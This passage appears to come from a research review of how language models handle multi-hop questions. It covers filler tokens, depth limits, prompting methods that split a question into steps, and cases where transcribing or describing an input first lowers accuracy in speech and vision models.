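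A model may answer some questions that look like two hops without taking two hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even though the answers were correct. This direct route was more common where a single fixed shift in the model's internal numbers could take it from the question to the answer. Which route the model took was only weakly related to its accuracy, so failing to find a bridge entity is poor evidence that a model can't answer the question.

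### Answers that appear before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the layer-by-layer account harder to apply to long chains. It applies the reading method used by Biran and colleagues to questions of two, three and four hops, with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. If the model works through the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the next one.

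On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at around layer 5 and the answer at around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position, around layer 6. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers, guided by the whole question, recall many loosely related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them, which would make an early answer something like a guess.

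The researchers kept only questions whose single hops the model could answer, but this doesn't rule out answers by association, which could surface before any hop is complete. Readings from such early layers are also noisy, although the inversion remained after the researchers tried to filter out the noise.

The early answer also seems to matter less in the better model. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens changed the prediction more than disturbing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it changed the prediction much less. So Llama may form an early answer without relying on it much. The glacier question has only two hops, and Liu and colleagues found no inversion at that length, so their results don't contradict the timing explanation for questions like it. They do give a reason not to extend that explanation to longer chains, especially since both models are small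 and old.

### Why filler and written facts do different things

Filler tokens mostly give a model more room for parallel work, while a written fact adds new sequential steps.

The formulas that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived for Gemma 3 show how large the difference is. They count operations on two numbers at a time. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding *T* numbers takes log₂ *T* rounds, so doubling the length of the prompt adds only one more round to each sum over positions. For Gemma 3 27B, the upper limit on sequential operations in one pass is

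11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens allows about 11,455 operations in sequence. Adding 300 filler tokens makes the prompt four times as long, which adds 2 × 20 = 40 operations, or about a third of one percent. A written token starts a new pass, and so makes up to another 11,000 or so available.

Filler adds a lot of parallel computation, but a result at one filler position can only influence the next position at a higher layer, so 300 filler positions don't provide 300 sequential steps.

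Brauer and colleagues looked at what models do with the extra positions. They used the logit lens to read DeepSeek V3's activations while it processed ten dots placed after a question, such as one asking for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6). The first atomic number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. The component questions in a two-step test try to detect this kind of failure from the model's answers alone.

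The experiments described earlier, in which the researchers swapped internal states between questions, show that the model uses what it holds at the filler positions. The researchers also tested which positions matter on questions with two facts. With 50 dots, copying the states at all the filler positions from a question that differed in only one fact moved that question's answer up the model's ranking by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the differing fact was readable moved it up by 65, and copying the other 41 moved it by 12, which indicates that the model handled that fact mainly at particular dots.

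The clearest comparison with written reasoning comes from small systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate values at the answer position, in order from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values formed in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to spread the usual single-pass computation over more positions, while writing divides it into separate passes. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on a single task, so it doesn't settle whether the two computations differ in kind.

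Filler still helps with some chains, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on two-hop questions with it. The extra positions may let a model finish the first lookup in an earlier layer, leaving enough layers for the second. Measuring in which layer the bridge entity appears, with and without filler, would test this. Filler might also let a model recognise the photograph in an earlier layer, but it can't make a name found in layer 20 available in layer 1.

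### Limits from the architecture and limits from training

In a standard transformer, the rule that information can't move down the layers within a pass comes from the architecture, and no prompt or further training removes it. The number of layers is also fixed when developers design the model. Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for the longest sequence of operations between written tokens:

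layers × (4 × log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

Here, *width* is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, and *length* is the number of tokens in the prompt. If the invented 32-layer model has a width of 4,096 and the prompt has 4,096 tokens, both logarithms are 12, so the result is 32 × 77, or about 2,500 operations. Doubling the width adds 128 operations, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. This formula counts operations differently from the one for Gemma, so the two totals aren't comparable. Developers can calculate this figure before training begins, and ordinary later training doesn't change it.

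Two lookups should fit within thousands of sequential operations, so a model that fails the glacier question probably has enough depth but does recognition and recall in the wrong order because of how it was trained. Evidence from vision-language models supports this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the LLaVA models both feed images into an existing language model through a small connecting module, but only Qwen recognises images early. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was trained for much longer, on over 4 trillion tokens of images and text. The models differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis, but the contrast shows that this broad design doesn't force recognition to come late.

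Training can also fit more steps into the same layers. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one pass. By their measure this doesn't increase depth, because the model is only making better use of the layers it has. A two-hop failure in one version of a model may therefore disappear in the next without any change of design.

Other designs relax the architectural limit itself:

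- **Looped transformers** can carry a result back to the early layers. If the invented model ran its 32 layers twice, an identity that emerged at layer 20 of the first run could reach layer 1 of the second. That only helps if the early layers can use it in that form, which is why Zhang and Chen's looped model passed the bridge entity on in the form of an input token.
- **Latent reasoning** feeds the model's final internal numbers back in as its next input, without turning them into a word. The possible sequence of hidden operations then grows with the number of silent steps.
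- **Recurrent networks** pass information from one token to the next within a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their depth can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so filler could add many sequential steps as well as parallel ones. The comparison between filler and written facts above holds only for standard transformers.

Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of limit apart when a developer keeps a model's design secret. Based on OpenAI's statement about depth, Sheffield and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra may be two or three times as deep as the company's earlier leading models, so its large improvement on multi-hop questions can't be attributed to training alone.

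## Other prompting methods that split a question

Most researchers who split questions into written steps have done so to get better answers, and only a few to learn what a model can do in one pass. Their methods resemble the two-step prompt and differ mainly in where they divide the work. Some break a question into smaller questions, while others, like the two-step prompt, separate the facts from the reasoning.

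Prompting methods that split a question all build on chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 solved 15.6% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K collection with an ordinary prompt and 46.9% with chain of thought. On an easier collection, writing out its reasoning raised its score only from 70.3% to 71.3%. Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because current models do far better on the same tests and many reason in writing even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

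### Splitting off sub-questions

A question in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* asks what government position was later held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The bridge entity is Shirley Temple, and the reference answer is Chief of Protocol, the official who looks after foreign dignitaries visiting the United States.

In self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on the compositionality gap, the model writes and answers its own follow-up questions within one response. For example, to find which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, the model first writes a question about who played Archer and answers "Shirley Temple". It then writes a question about which government position Temple held, answers "Chief of Protocol", and repeats that as its final answer. The prompt includes solved examples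 in this format.

Least-to-most prompting, also from 2022, spreads the same work over separate calls. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a first prompt that contains examples of how to break problems down, followed by the question to break down. Later calls answer the sub-questions in order, and each prompt includes the earlier answers. Decomposed prompting, from the same year, gives each kind of sub-task its own prompt, so one might find passages and another read them. The designer can also replace any of these prompts with a search engine or a small program.

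On SCAN, which asks a model to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, a 2022 OpenAI model got 16% right with chain of thought and at least 99% with least-to-most prompting. Press and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model on 125 two-hop questions that a popular search engine had got wrong. It got 17.6% right when answering directly, 46.4% with chain of thought and 57.6% with self-ask. Writing out the reasoning accounted for most of the improvement over a direct answer, and self-ask's follow-up questions added 14 correct answers.

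Least-to-most prompting had a smaller advantage over chain of thought with later models and simpler prompts. *IAO Prompting* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods without solved examples on PaLM-2 and GPT-4, which date from 2023. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.5% and GPT-4's from 90.1% to 91.8%. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, it raised PaLM-2's from 75.6% to 83.2%, but GPT-4's only from 90.3% to 92.6%.

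*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* tested a version where the experimenters supplied the sub-questions. Gemma 3 27B had to combine facts from two passages, often in different languages. For example, one call asked who played Corliss Archer, the next asked which position Shirley Temple had held, and a third gave the model both sub-questions, its answers to them and the original question. On questions where Gemma had previously answered both parts correctly but got the full question wrong, the average F1 score (here, word overlap with the reference answer) rose from 7.2% to 39.8%.

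The size of that rise is misleading because the rise was measured only on questions the model had already failed. But the three calls also beat chain of thought, both on these questions and on the full set. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound on what splitting a question could achieve, because the model never had to work out how to divide the question.

### Splitting the facts from the reasoning

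Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins proposed selection-inference in 2022 for reasoning over a given passage. One prompt has the model select the facts it needs for the next step. A second prompt shows it only those facts and asks for one conclusion, which is added to the passage before the cycle repeats. On ten logical reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method more than doubled its score with ordinary prompting and beat a 280-billion-parameter model given an ordinary prompt. Selecting facts is a recognition step, and passing them to a second call makes a cascade like the one in Prism, which starts from a picture instead of a passage.

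*Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) introduces PREP, a method for questions that depend on facts the model has to remember. The experimenter shows the model the question in one conversation and asks for relevant information. The experimenter then copies the reply into a new conversation, as if the user had written it, and asks the question there.

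For the Corliss Archer question, the first call might return: "Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in the 1945 film. She later served as ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia, and as Chief of Protocol." The first call has then done both lookups, and the second only has to choose among three positions. If the first reply named Temple but left out her later career, the second call would have to recall it. So where PREP divides a question depends on what the model writes in its first reply. With sub-questions, the experimenter can see which hop failed, whereas a wrong answer from PREP is harder to trace.

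Yu, An and Schubert wrote 100 questions about which of two objects is less likely to share a material with a third. For instance, a sky lantern and an eco-friendly toothbrush can both contain bamboo, but a golf ball doesn't. The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 58.7% |
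| Chain of thought | 65.3% |
| Make a plan, then carry it out | 67.0% |
| One message: give relevant information, then answer | 65.7% |
| Two messages in one conversation | 59.7% |
| Two messages in one conversation, information copied into the second | 64.0% |
| Two conversations, information copied into the second (PREP) | 67.7% |

PREP scored highest, but over 300 answers from three models it led planning by only two answers and chain of thought by seven. Models made better use of information they had written earlier when it appeared in a new conversation, as if from the user, than when it stayed in the same conversation. Yu, An and Schubert suggest that models trained to follow instructions pay more attention to what users tell them. If so, part of the gain from a two-call prompt may come from where the facts appear in the conversation, rather than from avoiding the difficulty of doing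 two things at once.

PREP also scored higher than direct questions on two of three published sets, by 3.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.0 on StrategyQA, and tied with them on OpenBookQA. A single message that asked for the information and then the answer achieved most of those gains. Smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, barely did better than guessing on the materials questions, even when they were given the relevant materials. This is the missing-inference pattern, which prompting for knowledge couldn't have fixed.

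Training can also teach a model to separate recall from reasoning. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Mingyu Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions and put a special token before each step, marking it as memory or reasoning. They trained small models on these solutions. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9% with a plain question, 69.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 78.0% after this training.

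The researchers then repeated the training with the two kinds of token shuffled, so that they no longer matched the steps. The model still scored 75.9%. Correct labels therefore account for about 2 of the 12 points gained over the plain question, and most of the rest probably came from learning to imitate GPT-4o's solutions. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 78.3% after the same training without any special tokens, 79.5% with shuffled tokens and 82.3% with correct ones. The labels seem to help a little, and more than the extra tokens alone do. But Llama without this training, when prompted to sort its steps in this way, scored only 58.0% on StrategyQA, lower than its score on the plain question.

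Evidence-first prompting, in which the model quotes the relevant lines before reasoning from them, is the nearest equivalent for long documents. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, call their version Evidence-Augmented Reasoning. The model analyses the task, copies out passages word for word, reasons only from those passages, and then answers. On long-document, multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 45.0% on its own and 63.0% when they gave it high-quality evidence.

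Guan and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is the decisive bottleneck. When they had the model try several extractions and kept the best one, accuracy rose by up to 11 points, while choosing among different chains of reasoning did not help. The oracle result supports their conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the correct answer when it extracted the evidence. It could therefore pick exactly the passages that lead to that answer and leave out anything that might mislead. The model still got 37% of the questions wrong with this help, so finding evidence can't have been the only obstacle.

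They also trained models to extract better evidence. Over eight benchmarks, this training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 48.1% to 55.6%. The same kind of training with a reward only for correct answers raised it to 53.1%, so rewarding good evidence added 2.5 points.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) compares a prompt that asks only for the answer with one that also asks for the numbers of the supporting lines. In one test, a sentence in a long book says that a character called Stuart is vegan, and the question is who can't eat brandade. The model has to find the sentence and know that brandade contains fish. With the second prompt, it writes the line number first and then "Stuart".

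On an easy set of two-hop questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost always right with either prompt. On the harder test with Stuart, citing lines improved the Sonnet and Gemini models' scores by 9 to 19 points when the text was 300,000 to 900,000 characters long, but did not improve GPT-OSS-120B's. Each length had only 16 combinations of planted sentence and position, so the gain at any one length depends on only a few answers, but it recurred across lengths. Citing a line number also doesn't involve stating a fact. It may help because the model picks one place in the text before it answers, though the instruction to answer only from the text could also have made a difference.

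The table lists what each method has the model write first and what it can see when it draws its conclusion.

| Method | Written first | Available to the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step prompt | What the model recognises | The input as well, unless the experimenter withholds it |
| Self-ask | Follow-up questions and their answers | Everything so far |
| Least-to-most | Simpler questions, then their answers | The question and the earlier answers |
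| Decomposed prompting | The result of each sub-task | Whatever the designer passes on |
| Selection-inference | Facts selected from a passage | Only the selected facts |
| PREP | Knowledge that bears on the question | The question and that knowledge |
| Memory and reason tokens | Recalled facts, marked as memory | Everything so far |
| Evidence-Augmented Reasoning | Quotations from the document | Everything, with an instruction to use only the quotations |

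### The same instructions in one call or two

Most of these studies tested whether a new method beats chain of thought. Such comparisons are useful to someone who wants better answers, but they can't locate a limit in the model, because the new method usually changes the wording, response length, solved examples and number of calls at once. Few of the studies tested filler or an irrelevant first step. The shuffled tokens and the different arrangements of PREP come closest to the controls that a two-step test needs.

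*ARR* (Yin and Carenini, 2025) keeps everything in one response and changes only the sentence that prompts Llama 3 8B for its answer. The full version tells the model to analyse the intent of the question, find relevant information, and reason step by step. Over ten sets of multiple-choice questions, the average score was 56.2% when the model chose an option without writing anything first, 68.1% with the usual "Let's think step by step", and 69.6% with the full version. A shorter instruction that mentioned only the intent of the question scored 70.1%, so telling the model to find information wasn't essential to the gain. The scores with these three instructions were within 2 points of each other, and all were at least 11.9 points above the score without writing.

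Diallo and colleagues compared one model call with two while keeping the instructions much the same, as did Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*.

| Method and model | Task | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAO, PaLM-2 | AQuA (algebra problems) | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| IAO, PaLM-2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 83.9% |
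| Ped-CoT, GPT-4 | Finding mistakes in arithmetic | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| Ped-CoT, GPT-4 | Finding mistakes in competition mathematics | 35.0% | 45.3% |

In IAO (input, action, output) prompting, the model writes a sub-question for each step, the facts it will use, what it will do with them and the result. Average accuracy on the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and AQuA, was 69.1% with chain of thought, 73.1% with IAO in one call and 74.2% with IAO in two. (The text of the paper gives the two-call GSM8K score as 82.3%, but only the table's 83.9% fits the average.) The 1.1 points gained by using two calls instead of one are hard to distinguish from noise. If Diallo and colleagues used the standard AQuA test set of 254 problems, the gain on that set is one or two problems.

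The second call also did little more than extract the final answer from the work of the first. All the recalling and reasoning happened in the first call in both versions, so we can't tell from the comparison whether PaLM-2 can do them together. The researchers' experiments with the template are more relevant. Removing the field for each step's result lowered average accuracy from 80.9% to 59.0%, and removing the sub-question lowered it to 68.9%. Writing down intermediate results therefore seems to matter more than asking about them, although a template with no place for results also leaves the model with no obvious place for its answer.

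In Ped-CoT, GPT-4 has to find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution. In the first call, it sees the problem and the earlier steps, but not the step it has to judge, and writes down the concepts, approach and calculations it expects next. In the second call, it sees the actual step and compares it with what it expected. For the one-call version, Jiang and colleagues joined the two prompts, so GPT-4 could see the actual step while writing its expectations.

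The two-call version located the mistake correctly in 26 more of the 300 arithmetic solutions and 31 more of the 300 competition solutions than the one-call version. Both differences are significant by McNemar's test, no matter how the two versions' correct answers overlap. The one-call version did worse mostly because GPT-4 accepted more faulty solutions. It accepted 35 of the 238 faulty arithmetic solutions with one call and 9 with two.

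Jiang and colleagues think that GPT-4 was "lazy", relying on the step it was shown instead of working out its own view. On this account, two calls helped because the first left out the step, which would have biased GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been able to form an expectation and compare the step with it in one response. Using two calls helped much less when the first analysed each step freely and the second turned that analysis into a verdict, with GPT-4 scoring 46.7% on the arithmetic solutions. Jiang and colleagues also refined the wording of the two-call prompts over many attempts without separately tuning the one-call version, so the table may exaggerate the difference.

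Answer options in a picture question could produce the same bias. A model that sees "Switzerland" among the options may describe a glacier as looking Alpine. A description written without seeing the question or its options avoids this, so if such a description helps, the experimenter should check whether the original prompt contained something that could sway the model.

### Models that split questions unprompted

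In 2022, a model usually needed an instruction or examples before it would break a problem down. Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning before they answer, and these models split questions into steps without being told to, so asking one a question end to end no longer gives an unsplit baseline. If a two-step prompt helps such a model while its reasoning is on, the prompt has improved on the steps the model would otherwise have used.

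A hand-written split could still help if models divide problems badly. Haibo Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined how often that happens in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short records of play from chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, with some invented rules mixed in, and asked for the rules. Two people sorted the failures of three reasoning models. A bad choice of sub-task caused 3% to 14% of the failures, depending on the model and the game, while mistakes in solving a sub-task caused 79% to 95%. The most common of these mistakes was doing arithmetic on things like card suits and chess pieces.

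The researchers also wrote a template, close to a recognise-then-reason prompt, that tells the model to identify the relevant cards or pieces, propose rules, and check the rules against further cases. Combining it with worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens raised accuracy on several of the invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%. Of the three, the template helped most in chess and blackjack. These gains are larger than we'd expect if the template only corrected bad splits. It may also have discouraged misplaced arithmetic by directing the models to the cards and pieces.

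*D-CORE* (2026) describes one case in which splitting a request by hand reduced how much a model wrote. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning about a request that required software tools. When the researchers divided the request into three sub-tasks, it wrote 799 tokens in total and got the right answer. They note that the approach doesn't always work, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

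*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports the broadest test of splitting with reasoning models. It compares one uninterrupted run of reasoning with a system in which a planner divides the question into steps, a separate call works on each step, and a final call combines the results. Both had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of multi-hop questions.

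| Limit on reasoning tokens | One run | Planner and separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

The planner did better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either system to reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of the 1,175 four-hop questions correctly only in a single run without the planner, and 72 only with it. McNemar's statistic for that split is 13.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The single run's advantage can't come from writing more either, because the planner system wrote about twice as much visible reasoning.

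Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single run can see, and *M* the messages that one call passes to the next. Since the calls produce *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here, *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The same holds for a cascade, where *C* is the photograph and *M* its description. But the theorem applies to an ideal reader that uses everything in *C*. A real model may overlook the fact it needs, so a message that states this fact plainly can be more useful than the full context.

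Their experiments with damaged text support this. They gave Qwen3-30B questions with some words in the context masked or replaced at random. The single run did better with 30% of the text damaged, but the planner did better with 70% damaged, most clearly when random words had replaced the originals. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single run's lead but did not reverse it.

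The effect of a structured instruction within one run varied by model. Tran and Kiela asked models to identify ambiguities in the question, weigh interpretations and choose one before answering. At 1,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the four-hop questions from 33.1% to 35.4% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 26.0% to 23.1%. For code, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that solved examples and chain of thought did little for GPT-4o or made it worse, while Qwen2.5 still gained a lot from solved examples. The best method also varied by task in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), where chain of thought and planning did best on mathematics and a method that alternates reasoning with actions did best on code.

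## When a written recognition step lowers accuracy

In Tran and Kiela's tests, dividing a question into steps lowered accuracy once the undivided run had enough tokens to reason. A written recognition step can also lower accuracy, which makes the two-step gain negative. This can happen mainly because the description leaves out something the answer needs or contains a mistake that the model then reasons from.

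### What a description leaves out

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, express the first cost as an inequality. Let *V* be the picture, *Q* the question, *D* the description and *A* the answer:

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) ≤ I(*D*; *V* | *Q*)

Here, *I* is the same measure of information as in Tran and Kiela's theorem, and "| *Q*" means the question is known. So the answer can't carry more information about the picture than the description does.

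Suppose a test asks which country a glacier is in, using photographs of four glaciers in four countries, each shown equally often. Picking out one of four takes 2 bits of information. If the description records only whether the ice ends in a lake, as it does for two of the four glaciers, it carries 1 bit. A model given only this description can get at most half of the questions right, however well it reasons. A description as short as "Perito Moreno glacier" is enough, though, because the model recalls the country from memory.

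The bound holds only when the experimenter withholds the picture, because everything in the answer that depends on the picture must then come through the description. If the model can still see the picture, the answer can draw on both. The MIRL method keeps the picture in the prompt, and the paper offers the bound only "by analogy" to the theorem behind it. If accuracy falls while the picture is still available, information missing from the description can't be the whole explanation.

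Models lost little accuracy on ordinary image questions when they worked from their own descriptions instead of the picture. We should expect larger losses when the relevant detail is hard to put into words.

Zhang and colleagues also score descriptions by how much they depend on the picture, comparing the probability the model gives each token with and without it. "Moreno" would score high for our photograph, while "a scenic landscape" would score low, because the model might have written it without the picture. On six benchmarks, descriptions with higher scores more often led to right answers. On MathVista, accuracy rose from about 32% for the lowest-scoring group to 80% for the highest. Some of this may be because clear, easy pictures produce both high scores and right answers. The score also doesn't measure relevance, so an exact count of the clouds could score as well as the glacier's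 name.

### How a wrong first step misleads

Suppose a model is unsure which glacier the photograph of Perito Moreno shows. It gives a 40% chance to Grey Glacier in Chile, 35% to Perito Moreno in Argentina, and 25% to Upsala Glacier, also in Argentina. If it has to write down the glacier's name first, it picks the most likely one, Grey Glacier, and concludes that the country is Chile. If it names the country immediately, it can add the probabilities of the two Argentine glaciers, which total 60%, and correctly answer Argentina. The recognition step makes the model commit to one glacier, which it doesn't need to do to get the country right.

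If the photograph is still available, the model could in principle notice the mistake. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested whether a model does this in speech translation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to transcribe English speech and then translate it into one of six languages. The recording stayed in the prompt during translation. They then replaced parts of the transcripts with fluent nonsense, for example changing "The crust is about 70 km thick" to "The sun shines about 70 km thick".

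As the researchers replaced more of the words in the transcript, up to 30%, the translations got worse at almost the same rate as when the model had only the transcript. They estimated that the recording accounted for about 2% of the influence on the translation. The model behaved like a cascade, translating almost entirely from the transcript, even though it still had access to the recording.

The habit seems to come from training, where the model learned to translate speech using only correct transcripts. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues trained a new model with wrong words in a quarter of the transcripts, later transcript errors harmed its translations much less. The new model also translated undamaged speech slightly better, scoring 87.8 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 86.7 for the first model.

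We can't count on a longer response to correct a bad first step. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, describe a model that matched a side of length 73 to the wrong angle in a geometry diagram, then rechecked the diagram repeatedly and made the same mistake each time. The written steps didn't cause that misreading, and a direct answer might well have gone wrong too.

### Transcribing speech before answering

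Speech systems have long worked in two steps. A recogniser writes a transcript, and a second program uses it to translate or answer. Newer speech language models take the audio directly, so researchers can compare the two approaches.

A transcript loses the speaker's tone, but many questions don't depend on tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) predicts that on such questions a speech model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, as a cascade that uses the same language model. The paper's cascades used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to write the transcripts.

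One speech model, Ultravox, came close to this prediction. Its core is Llama 3.1 8B, so Billa compared it with a cascade that used the same model. When both systems misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared mistakes, the words had been recognised correctly, so the language model must have made the error afterwards. In other cases, both systems got the words wrong. In one question, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both answered New York instead of Toronto.

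For Ultravox, writing a transcript changes little on this kind of question. The model seems to work out the words internally and reason from them. Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its matching cascade, so we can't generalise this to all speech models. Using a different language model for the cascade's second step also made the two approaches look more different than they were. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade was 0.78 when both used the same language model and 0.65 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

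In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a transcript can raise a model's accuracy on one benchmark and lower it on another. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni each question as the original text, as a recording, and as a Whisper transcript of the recording.

| Input | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Exam questions (SpeechMMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 72.7% | 73.5% |
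| Recording | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Transcript | 67.4% | 59.2% |

The transcript raised accuracy by 7.5 points on the puzzles and lowered it by 11.0 points on the exam questions. Misheard words are unlikely to explain the whole loss. In a sample of 200 exam questions, Whisper got about 3% of the words wrong, and at least half of the transcripts had no errors. The model did 14 points worse with the transcripts than with the original text, so if misheard words were the only cause, it would have lost at least about 28 points on the transcripts with errors. The transcript also changed the form of the question and its options, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of misheard words.

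One type of puzzle, in which each person says whether the previous person lies, accounted for most of the difference between text and speech. Qwen2.5-Omni got 89.6% of these right from text but 52.0% from recordings, which is about chance. This resembles the shell game, where models recognised every swap but couldn't track the ball from pictures.

Hsu and colleagues also ran the puzzles with the same instructions for every input and allowed the model to reason in writing. The transcript fixed 219 of 1,000 answers and broke 119, a net gain of 10 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is 29.6). Many of the 119 may be puzzles on which almost any change to the input can flip the answer, rather than cases where a bad first step misled the model. Playing the recording 20% faster, which leaves the words unchanged, broke 129 answers and fixed 151.

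A separate recogniser can also help with background noise. Billa mixed in other voices as loud as the speaker and had the systems judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points and a Whisper cascade lost 2.6, so Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 points behind. The two systems use different language models, so this result is better evidence of Whisper's strength as a recogniser than of the benefit of separating the steps.

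### When tone matters

A transcript should do worst on questions about how something was said. Billa tested this with clips from television shows, but most of the speech models did no better than a cascade. On naming the speaker's emotion, the best cascade got 51.8% right, Gemini got 51.9%, and three open-weight models got between 30.2% and 43.6%. On detecting sarcasm, where guessing would get 50%, only Gemini clearly beat the cascade, with 68.1% against 60.0%. Pitch and loudness could still be measured inside the two models that Billa examined, but removing them barely affected Ultravox's scores on these clips. A model may therefore fail to use information that the recording contains and the transcript lacks.

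Hsu and colleagues report a much larger advantage for audio on MMSU, a benchmark in which stress, pauses, emotion or background sounds can affect the answer. On 2,420 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with a text-only prompt, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Some of Qwen's gap comes from formatting, because the scoring program couldn't parse 257 of its answers to the text-only prompt. Even if all 257 had been right, audio would have led by about 24 points.

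However, tone probably doesn't explain the rest. One task asks the model to choose a continuation for what the speaker said. Qwen scored 100% from the recording and 22.7% from text, about what guessing among four options would give. A transcript would normally be enough for much of this task, so the text prompt may have lacked the spoken words as well as the tone. If so, the 34 points measure the value of the whole recording rather than what a good transcript loses.

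### Written reasoning on perceptual tasks

Some tasks are almost entirely recognition and need little reasoning. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) compared two versions of a 10-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, the second of which was trained further to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
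|---|---|---|
| Identifying a speaker's gender | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| Questions about sounds in a scene | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| English listening exam | 78.5% | 88.8% |
| Following spoken instructions | 63.0% | 75.0% |

Written reasoning helped the model understand what people said, but made it worse at identifying sounds and reading text in images. Some of the apparent losses had causes other than poorer recognition. On Indonesian speech, the word error rate rose from 8.7% to 48.7%, largely because the reasoning version often translated the speech instead of transcribing it. Without the translated outputs, its rate was 12.8%.

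The MERaLiON Team suggest that long reasoning draws attention away from the audio, because they found that the reasoning version did better on clips under 10 seconds and worse on clips over about 30 seconds. But that version also had extra training on 423,000 text-only examples, which could have made it worse at processing audio whether or not it wrote anything before answering. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would distinguish between these explanations.

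### The case for interleaving

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* that a model shouldn't finish perceiving before it starts to reason. Their argument starts with the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, which usually processes the picture once, before the model begins to reason. If two different pictures produce the same numbers, no amount of reasoning will tell them apart. They propose that a model should be able to query the picture repeatedly, using its reasoning to decide what to look for.

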